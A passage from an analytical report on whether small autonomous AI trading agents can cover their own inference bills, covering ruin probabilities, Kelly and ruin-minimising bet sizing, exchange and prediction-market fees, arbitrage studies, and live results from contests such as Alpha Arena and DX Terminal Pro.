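For a 10% risk of ruin, the agent now needs capital of 4.6c/S², about 37% less than at half Kelly. The monthly bill that $1,000 can support rises from $11 to $18 at a Sharpe ratio of 1, and from $46 to $72 at a ratio of 2.

The next table gives the lowest possible chance of ruin for an agent with $1,000 that can borrow without limit and adjust its positions continuously.

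| Sharpe ratio | Low bill | Middle bill | High bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 12% | 66% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 19% | 87% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 2% | 73% |

No bet size can improve on these figures for the same bill, Sharpe ratio and starting bankroll. Even with a Sharpe ratio of 3 and ideal markets, nearly three in four agents would eventually fail to pay the high bill. Interest at rate r modestly lowers the risk of ruin, to (1 − rw/c)^(1 + S²/(2r)). At 4%, the 12% in the low-bill column falls to about 9%.

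### Why the policy calls for more leverage as money runs out

Because the position stays fixed, its size relative to the bankroll rises after every loss. The agent stakes k = 2c/(S²w) times the Kelly stake, which is more than full Kelly once the bill exceeds the bankroll's fastest possible growth. A poor agent that bets cautiously is almost sure to run out of money slowly, so a large bet improves its chances even though it may bring ruin sooner.

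Young (2004), in *Optimal Investment Strategy to Minimize the Probability of Lifetime Ruin*, studied people who want their money to last until they die. For someone with little money and fixed spending, the best policy was to borrow heavily to invest. *Theory of Dynamic Portfolio Choice for Survival Under Uncertainty* (1995) finds a similar pattern when investors can change their portfolio only once per period. The best policies range from extreme risk-seeking at low wealth to caution at high wealth, so the pattern doesn't depend on continuous trading.

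The required leverage quickly becomes unrealistic. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1, a $57 monthly bill and a strategy with 20% volatility should hold a position of $6,840. This is 6.8 times a $1,000 bankroll, 13.7 times a $500 bankroll and 68 times a $100 bankroll. With $500, a sudden 7.3% fall in the price would leave the agent with nothing. If the exchange required a maintenance margin of 5%, leverage could not exceed 20 times, and the agent could not keep the position once its bankroll fell to $342.

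The policy is also sensitive to errors in the estimated edge. If the agent estimates its average return at twice the true value, it takes a position half the proper size. Its average profit then only equals the bill, and ruin becomes certain. An overconfident agent bets too little under this policy because it expects a small position to earn enough, whereas it would bet too much if it staked a fraction of Kelly.

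A third drawback is slow growth. Without interest, the bankroll grows on average by the amount of the bill each year, and the agent never increases its position to compound its profits. Once it is rich, the agent would give up a lot of income by keeping this policy.

### Limits on borrowing

Bayraktar and Young think no credible financial adviser would recommend such heavy leverage at low wealth, so they solve the problem again with limits on borrowing. If the investor cannot borrow at all, the best policy is to put the whole bankroll into the risky asset whenever the original policy calls for more than that, and otherwise to follow the original policy. They had expected an investor who could not borrow when poor to take more risk when richer, but found that this was wrong.

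A higher borrowing rate has a less predictable effect. In the paper's numerical example, an investor spends one unit of wealth a year and expects to live another 25 years. Cash earns 2% above inflation, and the risky asset earns 6% with a volatility of 20%. If borrowing also costs 2%, the investor borrows whenever wealth is below 14.64 units. If it costs 4%, the investor borrows only below 10.62 units, and between 10.62 and 14.64 units puts all their wealth in the risky asset without borrowing.

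With wealth close to zero, however, the investor in this example borrows more at 4% than at 2%. Each borrowed dollar earns less after interest, so the investor needs a larger loan to have a chance of covering the spending. A high borrowing rate can therefore lead a nearly bankrupt agent to make larger bets, unless the lender also limits the size of its loans.

### A $57 bill on $1,000

The $57 monthly bill is the inference part of the middle reference bill. It comes to $684 a year, and $1,000 would cover it for 17.5 months without any profit.

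The last row of the next table applies the ruin-minimising policy with leverage capped at 2.2, the limit used earlier to guard against a sudden 23% fall in price. The strategy has 20% volatility before leverage.

| Policy | S = 1: ruin in first year | S = 1: ruin ever | S = 2: ruin in first year | S = 2: ruin ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | about 15% | 75% | about 15% | 29% |
| Half Kelly | about 3% | 91% | about 3% | 16% |
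| Ruin-minimising, no limit | 31% | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Ruin-minimising, leverage up to 2.2 | about 2% | 95% | under 1% | 40% |

With a Sharpe ratio of 1, half Kelly is more likely than full Kelly to end in ruin. Its average profit at the start is $42 a month, less than the agent's $57 bill. Full Kelly averages $83, enough to pay the bill and, with luck, build a small reserve. With a ratio of 2, half Kelly averages $167 a month, which more than covers the bill, so smaller bets make the agent safer.

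The unrestricted policy gives the best chance of lifetime survival in both cases, but its 5% risk at a ratio of 2 depends on leverage that a cautious agent would not use. Limiting leverage to 2.2 raises the risk to 40%. The limit protects the agent from large price jumps, which are not included in the other rows, but it also removes much of the income the agent needs to outgrow its bill.

### Surviving the first year

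Never running out is a severe test, since few people need their savings to last forever. In Milevsky and Robinson's example, the retiree with shares worth 14 years of spending has a 67% chance of running out eventually. If she is a 65-year-old Canadian woman, her chance of running out while she is still alive is only about 29%. An agent may likewise need to last only until its model becomes obsolete or someone shuts it down.

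The Gamma formula is exact only for an endless series of bills. For a limited period, Milevsky and Robinson calculate the mean and variance of the bills' total cost in starting dollars, then choose the Gamma formula's parameters to match them. In *Self-Annuitization and Ruin in Retirement* (2000), they used simulations to confirm that such approximations are accurate for retirees. The first-year figures for Kelly staking use the same method. For a fixed position, the formula for ruin within a set time is exact.

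With the $57 bill, the agent could last 17.5 months without trading, so whether it survives the first year is weak evidence of its skill. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, the policy with the lowest lifetime risk when borrowing is unlimited has by far the highest first-year risk, because it makes large bets early, while it still has money.

An agent that only needs to last for a limited time should therefore bet less. Bayraktar and Young's formulas cover an investor whose end comes at a random moment, with the same chance in every year. If the average remaining life is L years and there is no interest, their formula for the lowest chance of running out before the end becomes

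exp(−(1/L + S²/2) × w/c)

The best position is again a fixed number of dollars. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, a $57 bill and an average remaining life of one year, its average profit is two-thirds of the bill, compared with twice the bill for an agent that aims to last forever. The agent has an 11% chance of running out of money before its life ends. Without trading, the chance would be 23%, because the agent might outlive its 17.5-month runway.

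The middle bill is a harder test, because $1,000 covers it for only ten months. To last a year, the agent has to earn something. These are its chances of still having money:

| Sharpe ratio | After one year, half Kelly | Forever, half Kelly | After one year, ruin-minimising | Forever, ruin-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | under 0.01% | 21% | 10% |
| 1 | 48% | 0.4% | 47% | 34% |
| 2 | 81% | 57% | 86% | 81% |
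| 3 | 94% | 91% | 98% | 98% |

At half Kelly, all four agents have a better than 99.9% chance of paying the low bill for a year, mostly because their runway is 50 months. Each has less than a 0.1% chance of paying the high bill for that long.

With a Sharpe ratio of 3, most failures happen in the first year, because an agent this skilled soon either builds a reserve or fails. With a ratio of 1, almost half the agents that stake half Kelly can pay the middle bill for a year, but only about one in 120 of those survivors can pay it indefinitely. An assessor who finds such an agent still running after a year should check its bankroll, because an agent that still has near $1,000 is no safer than when it started.

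## Correcting for the costs and limits of trading small

All the Sharpe ratios so far have been net, meaning after trading costs. Results from tests on past prices may be gross, meaning before those costs. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, only 47 of the 80 studies that tested complete trading systems reported explicit transaction costs, so the returns in the other 33 may be gross.

### From a gross edge to a net Sharpe ratio

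Most exchanges charge a percentage of the value of each trade, so the yearly cost depends on turnover, the total value of everything the agent buys and sells. Buying $1,000 of Bitcoin and then selling it counts as $2,000 of turnover.

fee drag = turnover × fee

An agent that trades five times its bankroll a day at a fee of 0.05% pays 0.25% of its bankroll a day. Over a year, the fees add up to 91% of the starting bankroll if the size of its trades stays the same. If the agent breaks even before fees and shrinks its trades along with its bankroll, it loses 60% of the starting bankroll.

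Costs reduce the average return but hardly change the volatility, so

net Sharpe ratio = gross Sharpe ratio − yearly trading costs ÷ volatility

Suppose an agent has a Sharpe ratio of 2 before costs and a volatility of 20%, and turns over half its bankroll a day. Each trade costs 0.065% of its value: a 0.045% fee plus an assumed 0.02% for the other costs described below. The yearly cost is 182.5 × 0.065%, or about 12% of the bankroll, which lowers the Sharpe ratio from 2 to about 1.4. Leverage does not help, because it multiplies the costs along with the profits and the volatility.

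Required capital is proportional to 1/S², where S is the Sharpe ratio, so it roughly doubles if the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. With half-Kelly position sizing and a 10% chance of ever running out of money, paying a $100 monthly bill then requires $4,400 instead of $2,200.

The next table gives the net ratio for other amounts of trading, at the same cost per trade and the same volatility.

| Gross Sharpe ratio | Daily turnover 0.25 × bankroll | 0.5 × | 1 × | 2 × | 5 × |
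|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.9 | −5.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −4.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −3.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −2.9 |

An agent that trades 2% of its bankroll every 15 minutes turns over almost twice its bankroll a day. Frequent decisions therefore increase trading costs as well as the inference bill.

### Fees and account rules at three venues

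Hyperliquid is a cryptocurrency exchange known for perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset and never expire. Its *Fees* page lists a base rate of 0.045% for takers, who accept an offer already on the exchange, and 0.015% for makers, who post an offer for others to accept. Makers pay less, but their orders may never fill, or may fill just as the price turns against them.

The first volume discount lowers the taker fee to 0.040%, but it requires more than $5 million of trading in 14 days. An agent with $1,000 that trades five times its bankroll a day reaches only $70,000 in that time.

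Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket charges takers

fee = number of shares × rate × price × (1 − price)

The fee rate is 0.05 for sports, elections, finance, technology and the shortest-term Bitcoin markets, 0.01 for most other categories and zero for geopolitics. The fee as a fraction of the money staked is the rate times (1 − price). On a 50-cent share at the 0.05 rate, the fee is 2.5%, about 55 times Hyperliquid's taker fee. An agent that holds the share until the event is decided pays the fee only once.

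Makers pay no fees on Polymarket and can earn rebates, but the standard rebates require at least $200,000 of trading in 30 days. Fee rates also change, so a strategy that was profitable under one schedule may lose money under the next. Until 20 November 2026, for example, Polymarket charged 0.07 on all cryptocurrency markets and 0.04 on all political ones.

The main obstacle to trading US stocks with a small account used to be a minimum balance rather than fees. Customers who made four or more day trades within five business days in a margin account, which allows borrowing, had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA (2026), which regulates US brokers, abolished this minimum from 4 June 2026. Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to switch to the new rules, so some may still enforce the old one.

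Under the new rules, eligible margin accounts of more than $2,000 can borrow for trades within the day, according to Charles Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum*. An agent with $1,000 is below that threshold, so it can trade only its own money. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and 20% volatility would earn it an average of $33 a month, compared with $167 if it could borrow enough to trade at half Kelly. Most large US brokers charge no commission on ordinary stock trades, so its main trading cost would be the spread.

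### Spread, slippage and funding

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers (the bid) and the lowest a seller will accept (the ask). An agent that buys at the ask and immediately sells at the bid loses the whole spread, so each trade costs about half of it.

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, estimated spreads from an archive of 1.2 billion trades. Half the spread was typically about 0.7 cents per share in cryptocurrency markets and 1.6 cents in sports. At today's fee rates, a taker who buys a sports share worth 50 cents pays 1.6 cents for the spread and 1.25 cents in fees, so the purchase breaks even only if the true chance of winning is almost 53%.

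Costs on this scale can take most of the gain from a well-known mispricing. Qin and Yang found that shares trading between 80 and 90 cents paid out, on average, 0.98 cents more than their price. At the 0.05 rate, the fee on an 85-cent share takes about 0.64 cents of that.

Slippage is the difference between the price the agent expected and the price it gets. Part of it occurs when an order is larger than the best offer, so the rest of the order fills at worse prices. Small traders largely avoid this. The other part comes from the price moving before the trade goes through, which affects small orders as much as large ones. For example, if a language model takes 30 seconds to reach a decision, the price can change in that time.

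Perpetual futures never expire, so the exchange keeps their price close to that of the underlying asset through funding payments, which one side makes to the other at regular intervals. When the contract trades above the asset, holders who bet on a rise usually pay those who bet on a fall. At an illustrative rate of 0.01% every eight hours, a position costs 11% of its value a year, or 27% of the bankroll with leverage of 2.5. This cost depends on how long the agent holds the position, so trading less often does not reduce it.

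### Opportunities too small for large traders

A small bankroll also has an advantage, because it can profit from price errors too small to interest a fund. The clearest examples come from arbitrage, which means buying something and selling its equivalent at a higher price for a guaranteed profit.

Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election. A "no" share on A and a "no" share on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. This is the same payout as $1 in cash plus a "yes" share on C, and Polymarket lets traders convert one into the other. If the two "no" shares cost 60 and 70 cents and the "yes" share on C sells for 32 cents, a trader who buys the "no" shares, converts them and sells the "yes" share pays $1.30 and receives $1.32.

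That profit of 2 cents existed only while trading was free. At the current 0.05 rate for elections, the three trades cost 3.3 cents in fees, so the trader loses money. At a rate of 0.01, they would cost 0.7 cents.

Estimates of traders' arbitrage profits vary widely. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that arbitrage on Polymarket earned $39.6 million between April 2024 and April 2025, a period before the platform charged fees. The ten most successful accounts made about $8.2 million of that, and the top one made $2 million from 4,049 transactions.

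*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found only $291,424 in profit for the same period. It counted a profit only if the trader converted shares bought within about the previous ten seconds, or assembled a complete set within ten minutes. Saguillo and colleagues allowed about an hour between purchases. Prices can change in that time, so some of the $39.6 million was probably a reward for taking risk. The smaller figure is the better guide to what an agent could earn without risk.

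Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million in profit over their whole sample. Ten addresses took about three-quarters of the profit from conversions, and the median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to $0.08 in early 2026. More than half of the price errors they observed in spring 2026 lasted at least 50 minutes, which is long enough for a language model to act on them. But most errors didn't allow conversion, so anyone exploiting them had to lock up money until the event was decided. In the main trading sample, 5,923 complete sets held this way earned an average of less than $5 each.

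In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) measured how much money traders could put into such trades. They recorded the offers on 173 basketball games over one month. Only seven times during play could a trader buy a "yes" and a "no" share in the same market for less than $1 together, or sell the pair for more than $1, and these chances lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Combining bets on the winner with bets on the margin of victory produced 290 more opportunities, which lasted a median of 16 seconds.

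A trader who caught every one of them, spending at most $100 each time, would have made about $770 in the month, enough to cover the middle bill several times over. But one game produced most of the $210 from the seven single-market cases, and in 77% of the combined cases less than $100 of shares was on offer. Other programs were also competing for the same trades, and if ten had shared the profit equally, each would have earned $77.

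Polymarket charged no fees on these games at the time. The combined trades had a median profit of about 1%, which today's sports fees would exceed unless one of the two shares cost less than about 11 cents. Some of the trades would still be profitable, since most of them arose in the final minutes, when one team is often almost certain to win and the other team's shares are cheap.

A language model is too slow to make each of these trades, but it could write an ordinary program to watch prices and place orders. The model would then run only when the program needed changing.

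### Tiny accounts that grew very large

News reports describe small accounts that have done far better. MEXC (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a story about a program that began trading on Polymarket in December 2025 with $313 and made about $438,000 within a month. It bet on short-term cryptocurrency movements and won 98% of the time. The news site Finbold describes a second account that turned $82 into about $67,000 in three weeks. According to *Polymarket Bot Makes Over $200k in 3 Months*, a third made $208,000 from about $900 by betting on video-game tournaments.

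An assessor judging such cases needs to know how many accounts could have produced them by luck. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying a bankroll by M is at most 1/M, however the trader bets. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) counted 1,541,104 Polymarket accounts with measurable results between January and mid-October 2026. Dividing that number by M gives the maximum number of accounts expected to match each case by luck alone.

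| Reported growth | Multiple | Most lucky accounts expected |
|---|---|---|
| $313 to $438,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| $82 to $67,000 | 820 | 1,900 |
| $900 to $208,000 | 230 | 6,700 |

These are upper limits, because most people don't risk everything on such a long shot. They show that growth alone, even by a factor of 1,400, is weak evidence of skill when over a million accounts are trading. A high win rate adds little evidence, since a share that costs 98 cents should win about 98% of the time without any skill.

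The pattern of trades is better evidence of a real edge. The second account made 524 trades in ten minutes, and luck tends to cancel out over thousands of small bets. These programs probably had an edge because Polymarket's prices lagged behind those on the large cryptocurrency exchanges. Polymarket could reduce that edge, and on 7 January 2026, the day after the figures in the $438,000 story, it introduced fees on 15-minute cryptocurrency markets to discourage this kind of trading (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*). The analytics company Dune put the fees collected at $24 million in three months. Some programs kept winning. Finbold later reported that the first account had passed $550,000, but noted that most participants lose.

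The reports leave out programs that tried the same thing and failed. Studies of all accounts give a better idea of a newcomer's chances. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) compared each account's profit with what it would have earned if the direction of its bets on each event had been random. Less than 3.5% of accounts were either skilled winners or market makers, who earn the spread by posting offers to buy and to sell. Another 29% were lucky winners, and 67% lost money.

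*Whether Is Not When* (2026) tested 13,241 accounts that had traded repeatedly on when an event would happen. It estimated that 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill at predicting the timing, and that almost none could predict whether the event would happen at all. Some of the skill lasted, as 22.5% of the accounts that passed the skill test on the earlier half of the data also passed on the later half, compared with 9% of the others. The top 1% of profitable accounts made 80% of the profit.

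Results from Kalshi, a rival prediction market, suggest that the most active traders do best. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that users with more than 5,000 trades earned 1.5% of the amount they traded, after fees. They were 0.2% of users, and every less active group lost money on average. An agent that traded every 15 minutes would pass 5,000 trades in under two months. Reaching that number would not make it profitable, since many of the heaviest traders presumably kept trading because they were already making money.

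### When an edge cannot grow

A strategy's capacity is the most money it can use before its own trades exhaust the opportunity. In the basketball study, removing the $100 limit would have raised the profit on combined trades from $560 to only $2,033, however much money the trader had.

While the bankroll is smaller than a strategy's capacity, the strategy earns a percentage of the bankroll, and profits compound. Once the bankroll exceeds that capacity, the strategy earns a fixed number of dollars a month. The agent can still save what it doesn't spend, but adding those savings to the bankroll no longer raises its income. Copies of the agent that use the same strategy have to share that income.

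The earlier ruin formula for fixed stakes applies here, with the yearly bill c subtracted from the average yearly profit m. If m is greater than c,

chance of ruin = exp(−2(m − c)w/s²)

An edge worth $150 a month with a Sharpe ratio of 2 has a standard deviation s of $900 a year. If the agent starts with $1,000 and pays the middle bill of $100 a month, it has a 23% chance of ruin. Starting with $2,000 lowers that chance to 5%. If a competitor then takes half the profit, the agent earns $75 a month, which is less than its bill. If its savings earn no interest, it will eventually run out of money, however much it has saved.

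### Net income at four sizes

The last table again uses the agent whose costs lower its Sharpe ratio from 2 to 1.4. The agent trades perpetual futures at half Kelly, which requires leverage of 3.5, and its funding payments and receipts cancel out. It withdraws money once a month to pay its bill. Asterpedia's guide for traders, *FEES & SAVINGS*, lists Hyperliquid's withdrawal fee as a flat 1 USDC, a digital token worth about $1.

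| Average per month | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | Scales with capital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $12 | $117 | $1,167 | $11,667 | Yes, up to capacity |
| Fees, spread and slippage | −$4 | −$35 | −$350 | −$3,500 | Yes |
| Withdrawal charge | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | No |
| **Left to pay the bill** | **$7** | **$81** | **$816** | **$8,166** | |
| After the low bill ($20) | −$13 | $61 | $796 | $8,146 | Bill does not |
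| After the middle bill ($100) | −$93 | −$19 | $716 | $8,066 | Bill does not |
| After the high bill ($1,200) | −$1,193 | −$1,119 | −$384 | $6,966 | Bill does not |
| After the middle bill, if capacity limits trading profit to $500 | −$93 | −$19 | $399 | $399 | No, above capacity |

Trading costs take 30% of gross profit at every bankroll size. Even the agent with $100,000 trades only about $2.5 million in 14 days, half the volume it needs for Hyperliquid's first fee discount. Its slippage would probably be higher than the table assumes, because its orders are larger.

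Fixed costs make a small bankroll expensive to run. The withdrawal charge takes 12% of a $100 bankroll each year and 0.01% of a $100,000 one. Inference is also a fixed cost per decision. It was measured at $0.02 for qwen3.7-plus, which is more than Hyperliquid's taker fee on any trade below $44.

Even with a positive average, the agent can still run out of money. At a net ratio of 1.4, limiting the chance of ever running out to 10% requires starting capital of about $890 for the low bill, $4,400 for the middle bill and $53,000 for the high bill. With a gross ratio of 3, the same trading costs leave a net ratio of 2.4, and the middle bill requires about $1,500 instead of the $970 needed without those costs.

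## Checking the answer against live trading records

The calculations so far assume a Sharpe ratio for the agent. Live trading records could provide a measured one, but most cover only a few weeks, which is too short to tell skill from luck.

### How long it takes to detect an edge

A common test divides a trader's average return by its standard error, the typical size of the error that luck introduces into the average. The result is called a t-statistic. Over T years, the standard error of the average yearly return is the volatility divided by √T, so

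expected t-statistic = S × √T

where S is the net Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually look for a value of at least 2, which a trader without an edge reaches about once in 44 tries. The expected value reaches 2 after 4/S² years. The table shows what the agent would pay in bills while it waited.

| Sharpe ratio | Wait for an expected t-statistic of 2 | Low bill | Middle bill | High bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
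| 0.5 | 16 years | $3,840 | $19,200 | $230,400 |
| 1 | 4 years | $960 | $4,800 | $57,600 |
| 2 | 1 year | $240 | $1,200 | $14,400 |
| 3 | 5 months | $107 | $533 | $6,400 |

After this wait the agent has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because half of all records fall below their expected value through bad luck. An 84% chance requires an expected t-statistic of 3, which takes 9/S² years, or 2.25 years at a Sharpe ratio of 2.

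At the middle bill, an agent with a ratio of 1 would owe almost five times its $1,000 bankroll before its record was likely to prove anything. Most would go broke first. Those that lasted four years would have been luckier than average, so a survey of survivors would overstate their skill.

Paper trading (practising with imaginary money) protects the bankroll from trading losses, but the agent still pays for inference and earns nothing. At the middle bill, $1,000 runs out after ten months, two months before an agent with a ratio of 2 would, on average, reach a t-statistic of 2.

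Trading more often can shorten the wait, but only if the extra trades are independent. Detecting the bias of the 53% coin takes about 1,100 tosses, which is three years at one toss a day or 46 days at one an hour. Trades made on the same day provide less information than coin tosses because a single market move affects them all. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions in their DX fleets as independent made margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. At that ratio, 6,400 positions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

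The researchers also measured how much luck affects identical agents. In one pair with the same instructions but schedules 15 minutes apart, one agent lost $88 and the other made $21. In another pair, one made $9 and the other lost $75. In a separate test, groups with exactly the same prompt ended about $3,500 apart. An assessor who checks a record repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks significant will therefore find edges that don't exist. One of the researchers' own results had a 0.7% probability of arising by chance at the first check, 19% at a later check and 2.8% at another check after that.

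### Alpha Arena

The research company Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, the best-known contest between trading models. In its first season, which began on 18 October 2025 and lasted about 17 days, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news, every two to three minutes. It could then bet on a rise or a fall in any of six cryptocurrencies, hold its positions or close them.

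Published final balances differ between the two sources. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists figures that Nof1's founder shared when the season ended. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives percentage returns, which are converted into dollars in the table.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, Sina |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
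| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, which matches Sina's figure. The founder's list is the closest to an official one, but the choice of list hardly affects the conclusion, because in both lists two of the six models made money and the six together lost 28% to 30%.

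Qwen's 22% gain over 17 days is not evidence of skill. At a volatility of 100% a year, the standard deviation of a 17-day result is about 22%. Among six traders with that volatility and no edge, the best would finish about 27% ahead on average, before costs. Even a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 3 would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.65 after 17 days.

The losses are more informative because they show how much risk the models took. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 3 that bet half Kelly would have about a one-in-5,000 chance of losing 63% in 17 days, as GPT-5 did. GPT-5 either lacked an edge of that size or bet far too much for it, or possibly both.

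In one trade, Claude bought $67,000 of Bitcoin with about $10,260 in its account, a position 6.5 times its bankroll. If Bitcoin's volatility is 50% a year, a position that large is full Kelly only for a trader with a Sharpe ratio above 3. A price fall of less than 4% would have triggered liquidation, although Claude had set an order to sell after a fall of about 1.5%. The price rose and the trade made roughly $1,840 before fees, but Claude still finished the season down at least 30%.

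Fees dominated the results in Nof1's trial runs because the models traded too often for small gains. The company then instructed the models to take fewer, larger positions, each with a planned exit, and allowed them to use leverage. The number of trades still varied widely, with Qwen completing 43 in the season and Gemini 238, according to Sina.

A follow-up known as season 1.5 ran from 20 November 2025 to early December. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares and the Nasdaq 100 index. Each model had four separate accounts of $10,000:

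- a standard account with no extra rules
- one with strict stop-losses, orders that close a position once it has lost a set amount
- one that showed the model its rivals' balances and rankings
- one that allowed maximum leverage

The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their $320,000, and only 6 made money. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12% across its four accounts and 35% in the one where it could see its rivals' rankings. It made 158 trades in that account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Qwen had shown restraint in the first season but did not in this different market.

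Sina also cites Flat Circle, which tracks 11 contests of this kind. The median model made money in only two of them. That is better evidence about a typical agent than any winner's return, though most of these contests are short and they may share the same market conditions.

### DX Terminal Pro and herding

DX Terminal Pro tested many more agents. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,505 users each put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into an account called a vault. An agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B traded the funds in each vault for up to 21 days in February and March 2026. Users could set preferences and write a strategy, but only the agents could choose trades. The agents traded 12 newly created memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on popularity.

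The median vault finished with 49% of its deposit, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Users together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. This overall figure is much higher than the median because large vaults count for more in it and because it can include money the agents never traded.

Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it again cost about 4.6%. Fees on roughly $20 million of trading came to about $460,000, or $131 per vault.

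These results are weak evidence of how the agents would do in a larger market. Only agents were trading, so one agent's profit was another's loss, apart from any gains or losses by the pools that held the coins. After fees, the average agent was likely to lose money however skilled the agents were as a group. The organisers also eliminated the weakest coin at intervals, which does not happen in ordinary markets.

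The agents often made the same trade at the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a coin called FEET within one hour, with purchases peaking at 441 a minute. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. The vaults' holdings also became more alike. On average, the coins two vaults had in common made up 30% of all the coins either held at the start, and 47% by the end.

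Herding can turn a good idea into a bad trade, because the early buyers push up the price for everyone else. It also weakens the evidence. If N agents' results have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent tests of the average agent's skill. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,505 vaults would be worth about 10 tests, and with a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth two.

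The vaults shared a model and a prompt template, and small changes to the prompt changed how the agents traded. When the researchers moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first in tests before the launch, the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another test, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours for a coin that was being eliminated, although its holders were due compensation. The agents saw the price crash but misunderstood the rules.

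Users' instructions may have mattered too. Those who wrote concrete, numerical instructions were 4.2 times as likely to profit as the median user. Among the 87 who used only the sliders and never the chat, 41% made money. Users were not randomly assigned to these groups, so differences in their results may reflect experience rather than how they gave instructions.

### A fleet that mostly traded on paper

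DX's next system, the DXAP live alpha, ran agents that traded about 100 Hyperliquid perpetual futures. The record covers 69 days from 8 June 2026, with 91 to 117 agents active at a time. Most accounts started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Six users also traded with real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000.

By 26 July, the fleet had lost $217,000 after fees, and it would have lost $148,000 even without them. Barton and colleagues divided the agents by strategy, prompt and when they joined, and found no group with a statistically reliable profit.

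They also compared the fleet with human retail traders on the same exchange in mid-August:

| | DX agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips (a position opened and closed) that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per round trip | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median time held | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |

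The gap in winning trades is weak evidence because the agents made only 353 round trips in those four days. If these were independent, the nine-point gap would be 3.4 standard errors. But the agents shared a market, and correcting for that by the factor of 2.5 that the researchers found elsewhere in their data reduces the gap to about 1.4 standard errors, which luck could explain. The retail sample also came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. The cumulative loss is a stronger reason to doubt that the fleet had an edge, because it covers seven weeks.

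### Leverage that ignored volatility

The agents' bet sizing is easier to judge than their skill, because the effects of a sizing rule show up within days. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although the most volatile assets moved 5.7 times as much as the calmest. Under Kelly's rule, leverage would be 5.7 times lower on the most volatile assets than on the calmest if the Sharpe ratio were the same.

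| Volatility group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

The 205 positions that ended in liquidation were only 3.2% of the total but accounted for 74% of the gross loss. Each position had its own margin, so a liquidation did not empty the account. A typical $5,000 position at 5 times leverage put about $1,000 at risk, a tenth of a new account.

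The user's settings explained much of the leverage. Raising the risk slider by one level added about 0.4 to the leverage, and when users named a figure in their strategy, the agent mostly followed it. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its highest setting, although these agents held only about 11% of the book.

Making the agents think about the risk of liquidation didn't help. In 45% of entries, the agent calculated how far the price would have to move to trigger liquidation, but chose the same position size anyway. Of those positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. The researchers suspect that agents stated the distance mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade. They recommend that the software reduce leverage automatically when volatility rises.

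### What fixed exits were worth

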